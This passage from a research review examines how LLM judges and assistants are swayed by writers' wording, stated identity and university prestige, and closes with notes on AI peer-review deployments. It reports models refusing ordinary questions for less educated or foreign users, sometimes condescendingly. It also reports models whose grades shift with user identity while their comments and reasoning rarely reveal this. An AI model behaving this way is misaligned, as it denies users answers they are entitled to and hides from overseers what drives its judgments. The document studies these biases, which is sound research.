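Wording can also affect a verdict by suggesting what kind of person the writer is. A reader who notices a missing "the" may conclude that the author is foreign, careless or not very able, and then trust the science less. A judge model might do the same from the text alone. It can also get facts about the writer directly from the name and university on a title page, a biography in the prompt, or notes a chatbot has saved about its user. Deleting the title page removes some of these facts but leaves the wording unchanged.

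### Impressions from the text alone

In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) tested what readers infer about a writer from wording alone. Learners of Japanese had written emails asking for a recommendation letter or more time, or declining a request, and native speakers had rewritten each email with the same content. Each of 1,536 Japanese people read one email and rated its writer on five-point scales. Six models rated both versions of 145 emails.

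Each measure in the table averages three ratings. Status combines intelligent, competent and educated. Solidarity combines approachable, trustworthy and considerate, and fluency combines fluent, clear and precise. The figures show how many points lower the non-native emails scored.

| Measure | Human raters | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Status | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Solidarity | 0.49 | 0.22 |

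All six models rated the writers of the non-native emails significantly lower on all three measures. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, the Japanese model PLaMo Prime 2.1 and two small open models, which had the smallest gaps. GPT-5.4's gap in status was 0.05 points larger than the human one, but that difference is too small to show that the model is harsher than people.

Orita and colleagues explain the human ratings with the fluency principle, a theory from research on spoken accents. Under this principle, the harder someone's language is to process, the less favourably people judge them. An older explanation is that listeners place the speaker in a group, such as foreigners, and apply their stereotypes of that group. If processing difficulty is the main cause, non-native wording should lower fluency ratings most, status ratings less and solidarity ratings least. The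 gap in human ratings was by far the largest for fluency, as predicted, but the gaps for status and solidarity were too close to tell which was larger.

Five of the six models had gaps in the predicted order. They may have learned from human writing that awkward phrasing goes with low ability, which would explain the order without assuming that models find awkward text tiring. The models also seem to have relied on details of the text more than people did. Their ratings varied with the learner's first language in 17 of 18 combinations of model and measure, while the human ratings did not vary significantly with it.

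The models' lower ratings of the writer's competence rarely showed in their written comments. The ratings differed clearly, but at most 11% of the comments mentioned competence.

This experiment shows that a model can rate someone's ability lower because of wording alone, and the mechanism doesn't seem specific to Japanese. It is unclear how far this would affect verdicts on English science. The models here rated a person, whereas a reviewing model rates the work. A short email also gives little evidence of competence apart from its wording, while a paper has methods and results. Tone matters in a request too, so the native speakers may have made the emails more polite as well as more fluent. When judge models reviewed ICLR papers in native and non-native English, none clearly preferred the native versions. Either the judges' impression of the author didn't affect the score, or the non-native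 versions, which had no errors, were too polished to create a bad impression.

#### Scores by country

If models strongly penalised non-native wording in science, articles from English-speaking countries should get higher scores. Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, looked for this pattern in 117,650 journal articles from 26 fields. Using the criteria of the UK's national research assessment, GPT-4o-mini scored each article from only its title and abstract, so any difference between countries had to come from that text.

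After adjusting for year and abstract length, Thelwall and Kurt found higher scores for articles with Canadian first authors in all 26 fields, and the difference was significant in 21. But the results for Italy, France and Germany showed no clear advantage for English-speaking countries, and British authors did not dominate even though the criteria were British. Most of the ten largest publishing countries were associated with higher scores. The main exception was India, which spends a small share of its national income on research.

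Real differences in quality may explain part of these gaps. In veterinary science, medicine and agriculture, journals from countries where English is not the main language were over-represented among the lowest scorers. These journals also tended to publish less-cited work, and some of their articles summarised a topic for local practitioners without reporting new research. A country's low average score is therefore not enough to establish a language penalty, because it combines the effects of wording, topic and quality.

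The study is only weak evidence against a large language penalty, because the first author's country is a poor guide to their first language and someone may have edited the abstract before publication. To isolate the effect of the author, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only what the model is told about the person.

### Biographies in the prompt

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested models on questions instead of papers. They placed a short biography of the user before each of 817 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 SciQ questions about school science. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. The study appeared in the AAAI proceedings in 2026, but the models it tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) are now several generations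 old.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in one of their experiments. The biographies for each country had the same hobbies and similar language, and differed only in education.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
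| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

The results differed widely among the three models. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, although with another set of biographies its accuracy on SciQ fell two to three points for less educated users, including Americans. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on SciQ fell 26 points when the user was described as a less educated Iranian. By comparison, when Pan and colleagues rewrote SciQ questions in Appalachian English, three other models missed no more than 2% of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

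Llama 3's accuracy on SciQ fell by at least 11 points with every biography, and it fell more with the educated American's biography than with the less educated American's. On TruthfulQA, the biographies raised its accuracy. These results look more like distraction by irrelevant text than prejudice against a group.

Claude lost some accuracy by refusing to answer. Across both tests, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.6% when given no biography. GPT-4 never refused more than 0.2% and Llama 3 never more than 2.0%. When a less educated Russian asked which bombs release a much larger share of their energy as heat than conventional bombs do, Claude declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing. When given no biography, it correctly answered "nuclear". Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending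 or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users.

The biographies of non-native speakers significantly lowered all three models' accuracy on TruthfulQA. On SciQ, the evidence was weaker for Claude and Llama 3, and GPT-4 showed no significant drop. However, these biographies don't isolate the effect of stating that someone is a non-native speaker. One describes an Indian astrophysicist who writes "my English, not so perfect, yes?", so the model gets both a statement about the user's English and a sample of it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effects.

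In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested the effects of stated identity and dialect separately. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 VL 8B to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. In some prompts the user stated their race or nationality in standard English, and in others only the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English. Both models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but almost never refused when the instruction was in dialect. A test of stated identities therefore may not predict how a model responds to wording, or vice versa.

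#### Newer models

*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested several newer models with milder descriptions of the user. Some descriptions suited the question, such as a trainee researcher in the same field. Others were picked at random from a large collection and were usually unrelated to the question. The table gives accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about whether biomedical findings hold, and GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

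| Model | PubMedQA, no description | PubMedQA, suited to question | PubMedQA, random | GPQA, no description | GPQA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 | 31.2 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 | 54.7 | 54.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 | 63.6 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 | 62.6 | 60.4 |

A random description lowered PubMedQA accuracy in all of these models, but much less in the newer ones. None of the changes on GPQA was significant. The losses occurred even though all the prompts also told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant.

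Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a random description of the user had changed whether the model's answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something. One model refused to name the river that flows through the Iron Gate gorge because the user was an orthodontist, although it had answered "the Danube" when given no description.

These results suggest that the relevance of a user's description can matter more than the user's education. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on PubMedQA, scoring 57.6%, when the user was described as a relative beginner in the field, such as a school student preparing a project on the subject. But descriptions of people with the lowest reading level reduced its accuracy on GPQA from 54.7% to 48.5%. Irrelevant biographies can't fully explain the results for Claude 3 Opus, because it refused less educated Americans no more often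 than users without a biography.

When a description of the user changes a model's answer, the model may still have the relevant knowledge. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the same TruthfulQA questions with 18 different user identities, covering education, religion, race, career, age and gender. Accuracy varied by up to 3.8% between identities. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal activity, and it was right 86% to 87% of the time whichever identity the prompt stated. So the model still had the information needed to tell the answers apart, and the identity mainly affected how the model used it.

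In *Remembered as Brief*, a study from late 2026, Cahyono examined the notes that chatbots keep about their users. When the notes described a user as anxious and not good with numbers, answers to everyday questions about health, money or safety more often left out something critical. The share of answers with such omissions was higher than with irrelevant notes of the same length, by 12 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The increases for GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna were smaller and could be due to chance. The user hadn't asked for shorter answers, but a model might reasonably infer that an anxious person wants less detail. The notes didn't cover the user's English, so these results show that stated traits still affect recent models, but not whether low English proficiency does.

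### Universities and careers

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 machine-learning papers while changing only the author details. They compared affiliations with eight highly ranked universities, such as MIT and Cambridge, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Lagos and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. All nine favoured the highly ranked group. However, the author line on a paper is only loosely comparable to a biography of the person asking a question.

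The size of the preference varied greatly between models. For papers the conference had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the version from the higher-ranked university a better rating in 25.2% of comparisons and a worse one in 7.4%. For GPT-4o-mini, the shares were 15.3% and 6.2%. Llama 3.1 70B gave both versions the same rating 97.2% of the time.

Identical ratings can conceal a small preference, because the models had to answer in whole numbers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore also calculated a "soft" rating for the models whose probabilities they could see:

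soft rating = Σ r × P(r)

where P(r) is the probability that the model assigns to each rating r from 1 to 10. Suppose a model gives a probability of 60% to a rating of 6 and 40% to a rating of 7. Its most likely rating is 6 and its soft rating is 6.4. If a better-known university changes the probabilities to 55% and 45%, the most likely rating is still 6, but the soft rating rises to 6.45.

In the soft results, which count any difference of at least 0.01 points, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the higher-ranked university in 56.8% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 27.7%. This shows that the preference is common but not that it is large. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training has hidden the model's bias without removing it. A simpler explanation is that whole-number scores are too coarse to show a small bias.

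The bias affected some decisions. Compared with reviews without author details, adding a lower-ranked university caused Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to reject 17.5% of accepted papers, while adding a higher-ranked one caused it to reject 10.3%. Among rejected papers, adding a lower-ranked university moved 10.3% above the acceptance line, and adding a higher-ranked one moved 16.7%. Even a prestigious university sometimes turned an acceptance into a rejection, so many of these changes probably had little to do with prestige. The difference of six or seven percentage points between lower-ranked and higher-ranked universities is a better estimate of the effect of prestige.

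Career details also influenced the ratings. All nine models more often gave the higher rating to an author with 100 publications in leading venues than to one with none, and most favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate. Preferences between male and female names were smaller, favouring male names in some cases and female names in others.

The preference in this experiment could reflect assumptions about a country or a name as well as a university's reputation. The lower-ranked group included universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and the authors had names typical of each country. One Gemini review listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because of possible "resource constraints".

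#### Prestige within one country

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, avoided this problem by using only American universities. They paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University in Massachusetts, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. GPT-4o-mini judged ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, attributed to 40 invented names, as both editor and reviewer, and produced 402,500 responses.

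The penalties for lower prestige were small. The editor's quality scores were about 1.0% lower and the reviewer's 0.6% lower, and the reviewer's rate of recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. Names that suggested a particular gender or race changed the outcomes by 0.3% or less on average, but women at the lower-prestige universities fared slightly worse than men there. Because every author had an American affiliation, the study doesn't show how the model would treat the same names paired with foreign universities.

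The penalty in the editor's scores was 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in biology and 1.7% in the social sciences. Each field had only three or four papers, so these differences may come from the particular papers rather than the field. All ten papers were strong enough for *PNAS* to publish, and prestige might change more decisions among papers closer to the acceptance threshold.

A university's reputation may be useful evidence about a paper, because a reviewer can't check everything and a well-equipped laboratory may be less likely to make certain mistakes. Howell and colleagues object that the papers in their experiment were identical, so the affiliation added no information about the work. But the model received one paper at a time and had no way to detect this, so using reputation might still improve its average accuracy on real submissions. It would nevertheless be unfair to a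 good researcher at a little-known university, who would lose marks because of other people's work. It would also give less well-known researchers fewer chances to build the kind of publication record that raises the models' scores.

### What anonymous review leaves in place

Removing the author line hides the writer's university, career stage and publication record. Howell and colleagues note that this is easier to enforce with models than with people, because a program can remove these details before passing the file to the model.

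Zhang and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore a user's identity was less reliable than using a system to delete irrelevant facts about the user from the prompt. On TruthfulQA, the instruction reduced the variation in accuracy between identities by 11%, while deletion reduced it by 77%. On a harder test of general knowledge, the reductions were 73% and 89%, respectively.

Deleting the author's name doesn't hide who wrote a paper if the model recognises the text. GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers. The journal had published them after the model's training data ended, but earlier drafts or news coverage had apparently been in that data. The model stopped recognising the papers only after Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts. If a paper has a public draft and a distinctive title, a judge with web access could also identify its authors by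 searching for that title.

Anonymising papers may favour well-known authors if a model can still recognise them, because they could keep the advantage of being named while other authors lose it. In the same study, showing any author's name and university reduced the reviewer's recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points. This was more than the 0.5-point penalty for lower prestige, so anonymous papers did slightly worse than papers from either group of universities.

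A researcher who asks a chatbot about their own manuscript may also reveal their identity through their account. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues note that the coding assistant Claude Code gives the model the user's email address. They told 24 models that the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and asked them to grade a chatbot's answer. Of the 24, 21 gave lower grades than they did for ordinary users, and the drop was significant in 13. The average shifts for famous AI researchers were small, at 0.11 points out of ten for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in under 3% of their reasoning, so reading the reasoning would rarely show that the user's identity had affected the grade.

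Anonymous review leaves the wording unchanged, so a model can still form an impression of the writer from it. The models in the Japanese experiment were given no names, universities or biographies, yet all six rated the writers of the non-native emails as less competent. Many non-native writers now revise their text with a language model, which may remove the features that cause this impression. Orita and colleagues leave open whether revision has this effect, and what happens when the judge belongs to the same family of models that revised the text.

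## Whether weak knowledge and non-native wording compound each other

A judge model may have little knowledge of a claim's field, and the claim's English may also affect its judgment. These two weaknesses could add up, or one could make the other worse. The compounding hypothesis is that when a model has little knowledge of a field, its judgments depend more on surface cues such as fluency, so non-native wording affects them most in those fields.

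### Reasons for and against

One reason to expect compounding comes from statistics. Suppose a judge has two noisy but unbiased signals of a claim's quality, one from its content and one from its style. If their errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which gives style a weight of

w = (1/σ²_style) / (1/σ²_style + 1/σ²_content)

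Suppose a judge weights content and style in inverse proportion to their error variances. If the variance is 1 for content and 9 for style, style gets 10% of the weight. In a field where the judge assesses both equally reliably, style gets 50%. So even a sensible judge would rely more on style in an unfamiliar field, provided that polished writing tends to accompany sound work. It's unclear whether language models weigh evidence in a similar way.

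Knowledge also helps a reader understand a clumsy sentence. A model that knows the protein CSK inhibits SRC can probably work out what the writer of a garbled sentence about the two meant. But it might also misread a false claim as a true one and accept it.

However, knowledge can make a reader more sensitive to wording that carries meaning, which may be why a change of tense affected psychologists more than laypeople in the study by Peters and colleagues. (The researchers didn't measure how familiar each rater was with the topic, so general training may explain part of this.) The hypothesis is therefore plausible only for wording that doesn't affect the content. A model that lacks the knowledge to judge a claim can also answer "uncertain", as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did for 95% of claims about atomic nuclei, and wording then has little chance to change the verdict.

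### A worked example

Suppose that a judge's impressions of true claims and of false claims each follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The centres of the two curves are 2 units apart in fields where its knowledge is strong and 0.5 units apart where it is weak. In both cases, the threshold for accepting a claim is midway between the centres. Non-native wording lowers every impression by 0.3. All these numbers are assumptions.

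If d is the distance between the curves and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x, then with non-native wording

true claims rejected = Φ(−d/2 + 0.3)

false claims accepted = Φ(−d/2 − 0.3)

For native wording, leave out the 0.3. The table assumes that half the claims are true.

| Field and wording | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, native | 16% | 16% | 84.1% |
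| Known, non-native | 24% | 10% | 83.1% |
| Unknown, native | 40% | 40% | 59.9% |
| Unknown, non-native | 52% | 29% | 59.4% |

In the unknown field, non-native wording causes the judge to reject 12 more of every 100 true claims and 11 more of every 100 false ones. The extra correct rejections nearly cancel out the extra errors, so accuracy falls by only about half a percentage point. This small drop understates the harm to researchers whose correct claims are rejected.

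The harm does not show up in overall accuracy because half the claims in the example are false. If 90% were true, non-native wording would lower accuracy by 6.9 points in the known field and 9.6 points in the unknown one. A study of wording should therefore report error rates for true and false claims separately.

The penalty in this example is 0.3 in both fields, so the judge doesn't rely more on style in the unknown field. The penalty leads it to reject more true claims there only because more of them lie close enough to the threshold for the penalty to change the verdict. The compounding hypothesis predicts a larger penalty in the unknown field. If the penalty there were 0.6, the judge would reject 64% of true claims, though accuracy would still be 58.3%.

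Whether the harm appears to compound also depends on how it is measured. Wrongful rejections rise by more percentage points in the unknown field than in the known one (12 versus 8), but by a smaller factor (1.3 versus 1.5). The same ambiguity appears in real results. On the ARC science questions that Lee and colleagues rewrote at level A, GPT-4o-mini's error rate rose by 13.9 points, from 7.8% to 21.7%, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by only 9.7, from 2.5% to 12.2%. Yet Gemini's error rate grew almost fivefold, and GPT-4o-mini's didn't quite triple.

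One way to avoid this problem is to convert each rejection rate back into a position on the normal curve. In the example, the rates of 16% and 24% correspond to −1 and −0.7, and 40% and 52% to −0.25 and 0.05. The difference is 0.3 in both fields, which is the penalty the example started with. On this scale, a larger difference in the unknown field would mean that the judge gives more weight to wording there, if its impressions are roughly normally distributed.

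### Longer words and higher scores

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT's scores for journal articles rose with features such as longer words and sentences. The study used 99,277 articles from many fields that British universities had submitted to the 2021 national research assessment, which divides research into 34 subject units. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini scored each article from its title and abstract, and the researchers averaged the three models' scores. None of these models is close to the best models of late 2026.

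Abstracts with more syllables per word got significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 28 of the 34 units, while expert scores correlated significantly with word length in only 11. Abstracts that were harder to read by the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which combines word and sentence length, got significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 units and lower ones in one. They got higher expert scores in nine units and lower ones in six, including politics, education and several humanities subjects.

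ChatGPT's correlations with word length were modest in every field: 0.27 in clinical medicine, 0.26 in physics, 0.24 in chemistry, 0.21 in engineering and philosophy, 0.19 in history, and about 0.15 in education and English literature. Even the highest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ranking of articles.

The assessors had destroyed the scores of individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article the average score of the department that submitted it. This weakens the comparison with experts, because an average can't reflect differences between articles from the same department and will tend to correlate more weakly with any feature of an abstract than individual scores would. In the journal version, *Which abstract stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026), they acknowledge that this may explain some of the gap.

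The study also had individual scores for 500 articles in each of six health and life science units. Thelwall, an information scientist, estimated the quality of these articles himself, so the scores don't come from specialists in each field. The table gives the correlation of each set of scores with syllables per word.

| Unit | ChatGPT | Thelwall's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.348 | 0.215 |
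| Psychology | 0.247 | 0.116 |
| Clinical medicine | 0.220 | 0.039 |
| Allied health professions | 0.216 | 0.041 |
| Public health | 0.056 | −0.067 |
| Biological sciences | 0.049 | 0.035 |

Two table captions seem to be swapped in the March 2026 preprint. These syllables-per-word figures appear under "Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level", and the grade-level figures appear under "syllables per word". The preprint's text gives the clinical medicine correlations as 0.220 and 0.039 for syllables per word, and 0.329 and 0.124 for grade level. Figures for the full set of articles confirm the swap. For example, the text gives a syllable correlation of 0.273 for clinical medicine, which appears in the table captioned as grade level. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because ChatGPT's correlations are higher than Thelwall's in both tables.

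The correlation between ChatGPT's scores and word length is a poor guide to bias on its own. It is six times as high in agriculture as in public health, but Thelwall's scores also rise with word length in agriculture, so the gap between ChatGPT's correlation and Thelwall's is about 0.13 in both fields. The gap is widest in clinical medicine, a field where previous research had found unusually poor agreement between ChatGPT's scores and experts' scores. This fits the compounding hypothesis if poor agreement reflects poor knowledge. But each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.09, and the study didn't measure the models' knowledge of any of the fields.

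Part of the gap could also come from noise, because random error in a score weakens its correlation with other measures. Each ChatGPT score is an average over many runs, while Thelwall's is a single estimate. If only half the variation in the estimates reflected real differences in quality, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.20 × √0.5, or 0.14. In clinical medicine, the estimates would have to be about 97% noise to reduce a correlation of 0.220 to 0.039. That percentage could be lower after allowing for sampling error, but noise probably isn't the whole explanation. Citation rates, which are also available for individual articles, had weaker and usually negative correlations with grade level in several biomedical, science and engineering units.

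#### From complexity to proficiency

These correlations don't show that longer words raise an article's score. Within clinical medicine, laboratory studies may use longer technical terms than surveys of patients, and ChatGPT may score them higher because of their methods. Nobody reworded the abstracts while keeping the research the same, so the effect of vocabulary can't be separated from the effect of the research.

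Even if complex wording did raise scores, that wouldn't amount to a penalty for non-native English. The formula for the Flesch–Kincaid grade is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"The drug did not lower blood pressure in any of the patients" has 12 words and 16 syllables, which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 4.8. If a learner leaves out both instances of "the", the sentence gets shorter but its average word length rises. These changes cancel out, so the grade is still 4.8 despite the errors.

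The rewritten ICLR papers had no such mistakes, and their readability hardly changed. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report Gunning Fog scores of 17.4 for the native versions and 16.8 for the non-native ones. The score rises with sentence length and the share of complex words, so a judge that rewarded complexity would slightly favour the native versions, but none of the six clearly did.

#### Claims of novelty and tidy formatting

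The effect of other surface cues also varies by field. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) searched 99,245 articles from the same assessment for 282 phrases such as "for the first" and "a novel approach". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one, and these articles had higher average ChatGPT scores than the rest in all four broad subject groups. The difference ranged from 0.080 points in health and life sciences to 0.106 in social sciences, on a scale from 1 to 4.

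The increase was mostly in marks for originality. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 points higher for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour. Higher originality marks are reasonable if the articles were more original. But a model that sees only the abstract can check a claim of novelty only against what it knows, so the hypothesis predicts a larger increase in fields it knows less well. The four groups differed by less than 0.03 points overall, and again there was no measure of the models' knowledge to compare them with.

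*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether judge models prefer answers with markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text) to answers in plain prose. The preference was strongest for technical and factual questions and weakest for creative writing. On a separate benchmark, the judges tended to agree with the reference verdicts less often in mathematics and reasoning than in writing. In mathematics, then, the judges tended to be both less reliable and more influenced by format, which fits the hypothesis. But each topic had only ten questions, and headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to follow. The pattern also varied between models, and GPT-4o slightly preferred plain prose for coding questions.

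### An experiment that varies both

A non-exhaustive search in late 2026 found no experiment that varied both the field and the writer's English proficiency and measured a judge's verdicts. Lee and colleagues came close when they rewrote MMLU questions, which cover many subjects, at two levels of proficiency. But the models answered the questions instead of judging claims, and the main results combine all the subjects. The dataset from Zhou and colleagues consists of writing tasks, and the ICLR papers are all about machine learning.

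A suitable experiment would start with pairs of true and false claims in several fields, such as "CSK inhibits SRC" and "CSK activates SRC". Each claim would appear in native wording and at several levels of learners' English, while the instructions to the judge stayed in standard English. People who know each field would check that every version kept the original meaning.

If one version of a claim failed that check, the researchers would have to drop the claim at every level, or the levels would contain different claims. This is a real risk, since Lee and colleagues excluded questions whose vocabulary they couldn't simplify enough, such as complex ones on professional law. If hard questions are missing from the learner versions of one subject but not of another, a comparison between the subjects mixes the effect of wording with that of the missing questions.

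Researchers need to test the judge's knowledge separately. They could ask the model open questions in standard English about the facts behind each claim, such as what CSK does to SRC. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) has a similar item in its checklist for researchers, on whether they have validated a model's judging and its general performance separately in each language.

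Testing knowledge claim by claim is better than labelling whole fields as known or unknown, because fields also differ in other ways. Suppose non-native wording did more harm in nuclear physics than in medicine. The cause could be weaker knowledge, longer sentences or claims that are easier to garble, and researchers couldn't tell which, even with thousands of claims from the same two fields. With several judge models, they could compare a model that knows a claim with one that doesn't, while keeping the claim and its wording the same. They could also give the judge the relevant fact in a randomly chosen half of the runs. If non-native wording did less harm in those runs, a lack of knowledge must have contributed to the harm. But the judge would then have a reference to check the claim against, so the result might not apply exactly to knowledge learned in training.

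Testing with false claims as well as true ones can separate two ways that non-native wording does harm. If the judge gives claims lower scores because of the wording, it will accept fewer true claims and fewer false ones, as in the worked example. If it misreads the wording, it will confuse true claims with false ones, rejecting more of the true and accepting more of the false. Lowering the acceptance threshold could correct for the lower scores but not for the misreading.

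### How many claims it would take

Detecting compounding requires many more claims than detecting an average effect of wording. Suppose that there are N true claims, half known to the judge and half unknown, and that it judges each claim in both wordings. For each claim, take the difference between the two results, and let s be the standard deviation of these differences. The average effect of wording then has a standard error of

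s / √N

Compounding is the effect for unknown claims minus the effect for known ones. Each of these rests on only N/2 claims, and the uncertainty of both goes into the difference, so its standard error is

√(s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2)) = 2s / √N

This is twice as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, halving this one takes four times as many claims. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the same factor of four for experiments that compare separate groups of people. ("Interaction" is the statistical term for a case where one factor changes the effect of another.)

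The factor is four only if the compounding is as large as the average effect. If wording lowers scores by 10 points on average, the drop would have to be 5 points for known claims and 15 for unknown ones. Gelman thinks it is more reasonable to start by assuming an interaction half the size of the average effect, which takes 16 times the sample needed to detect the average effect. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. When it did detect one, the estimate would on average be more than three times the true size.

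In the worked example, wrongful rejections rise by an average of 10.1 points, and the rise differs by 3.5 points between the fields. Suppose the change of wording turns 15% of true claims from accepted to rejected and 5% from rejected to accepted, which gives a net loss of 10 points and an s of about 0.44. An effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting the average effect of wording would then take about 150 true claims, detecting compounding of the same size would take about 600, and detecting the 3.5-point difference would take about 4,800.

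A test that starts from a known effect has a similar problem. The research methods blog Data Colada gives the example of an experiment with 100 people in two groups. A follow-up to show that another factor reduces the effect by 70% would need 800 people in four groups. For a judge model, that factor might be knowledge of the field.

Data Colada also warns against inferring an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and another isn't. In the ICLR experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash significantly preferred confident to hedged wording among accepted papers (41% to 28%) but not among rejected ones (31% to 26%). This doesn't show that confident wording matters more in accepted papers, because the net preferences of 13 and 5 points differ by only 8, and the standard error of that difference is about 7. Macharla Vasu and colleagues rightly say that such differences don't establish an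 interaction.

Dividing the same papers by subject area would be even less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the native and non-native versions different ratings for 40% of papers. At that rate, with 24 papers in each area, its net preference within an area would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a moderate bias in one area could easily go unnoticed.

Repeated runs can reduce the uncertainty too. If each wording gets k runs, the variance of the differences is

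s² = τ² + 2σ²/k

where σ is the random variation between runs and τ is how much the real effect of wording varies from claim to claim. More runs shrink the second term but leave τ² unchanged, so beyond a certain point only more claims help. Recording a score as well as a verdict should also reduce the number needed, because a score can register a small drop in the judge's impression even when the claim stays on the same side of the threshold.

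## Using model judges with researchers from different backgrounds

Conferences already use model judges on real submissions, although it is still unclear how a model's knowledge of a field and an author's English together affect the model's judgments. The first conference-wide deployment was at AAAI-26, a large artificial intelligence conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that a system that could run code and search the web reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. Every paper got one review labelled as AI-generated, in addition to at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer.

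In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Only 13.8% of reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, and authors sent 575 responses about AI reviews, so the results may not represent most authors' views.

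Other venues are trying similar systems. Kim, Yoon and colleagues mention the "Fast Track" process of the medical journal *NEJM AI*. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the journal *TMLR* is introducing an AI reviewer to assess soundness, and that the language technology conference EMNLP is showing AI reviews only to authors, after they have responded to the human reviews. A non-exhaustive search in late 2026 found no deployment that reported results by the authors' first language or country, so these trials don't show whether non-native writers get worse AI reviews.

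### What the rules allow

Most venues' rules concern human reviewers who ask a chatbot for help, which is a more common practice. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) collected the rules of 111 leading venues in May 2026. Of 63 AI conferences, 51% allowed some use, 21% banned it and 27% had no policy. Of 48 medical journals, 58% banned it and 38% allowed some use, usually on condition that reviewers did not upload the manuscript.

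*Nature* and *PNAS* let reviewers use a model to improve their wording, and *Nature* forbids putting confidential content into public tools. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows limited help, but reviewers must disclose it and attach the assessment they first wrote themselves. Reviewers who polish their English with a model must therefore also submit the unpolished text, which only senior committee members may see. NeurIPS is running an experiment in which volunteer reviewers work without a model, with open-ended help or with structured help. At AAAI-27, people alone will make the decisions, and reviewers will see the AI review only after submitting their own, which should keep it from shaping their first opinion.

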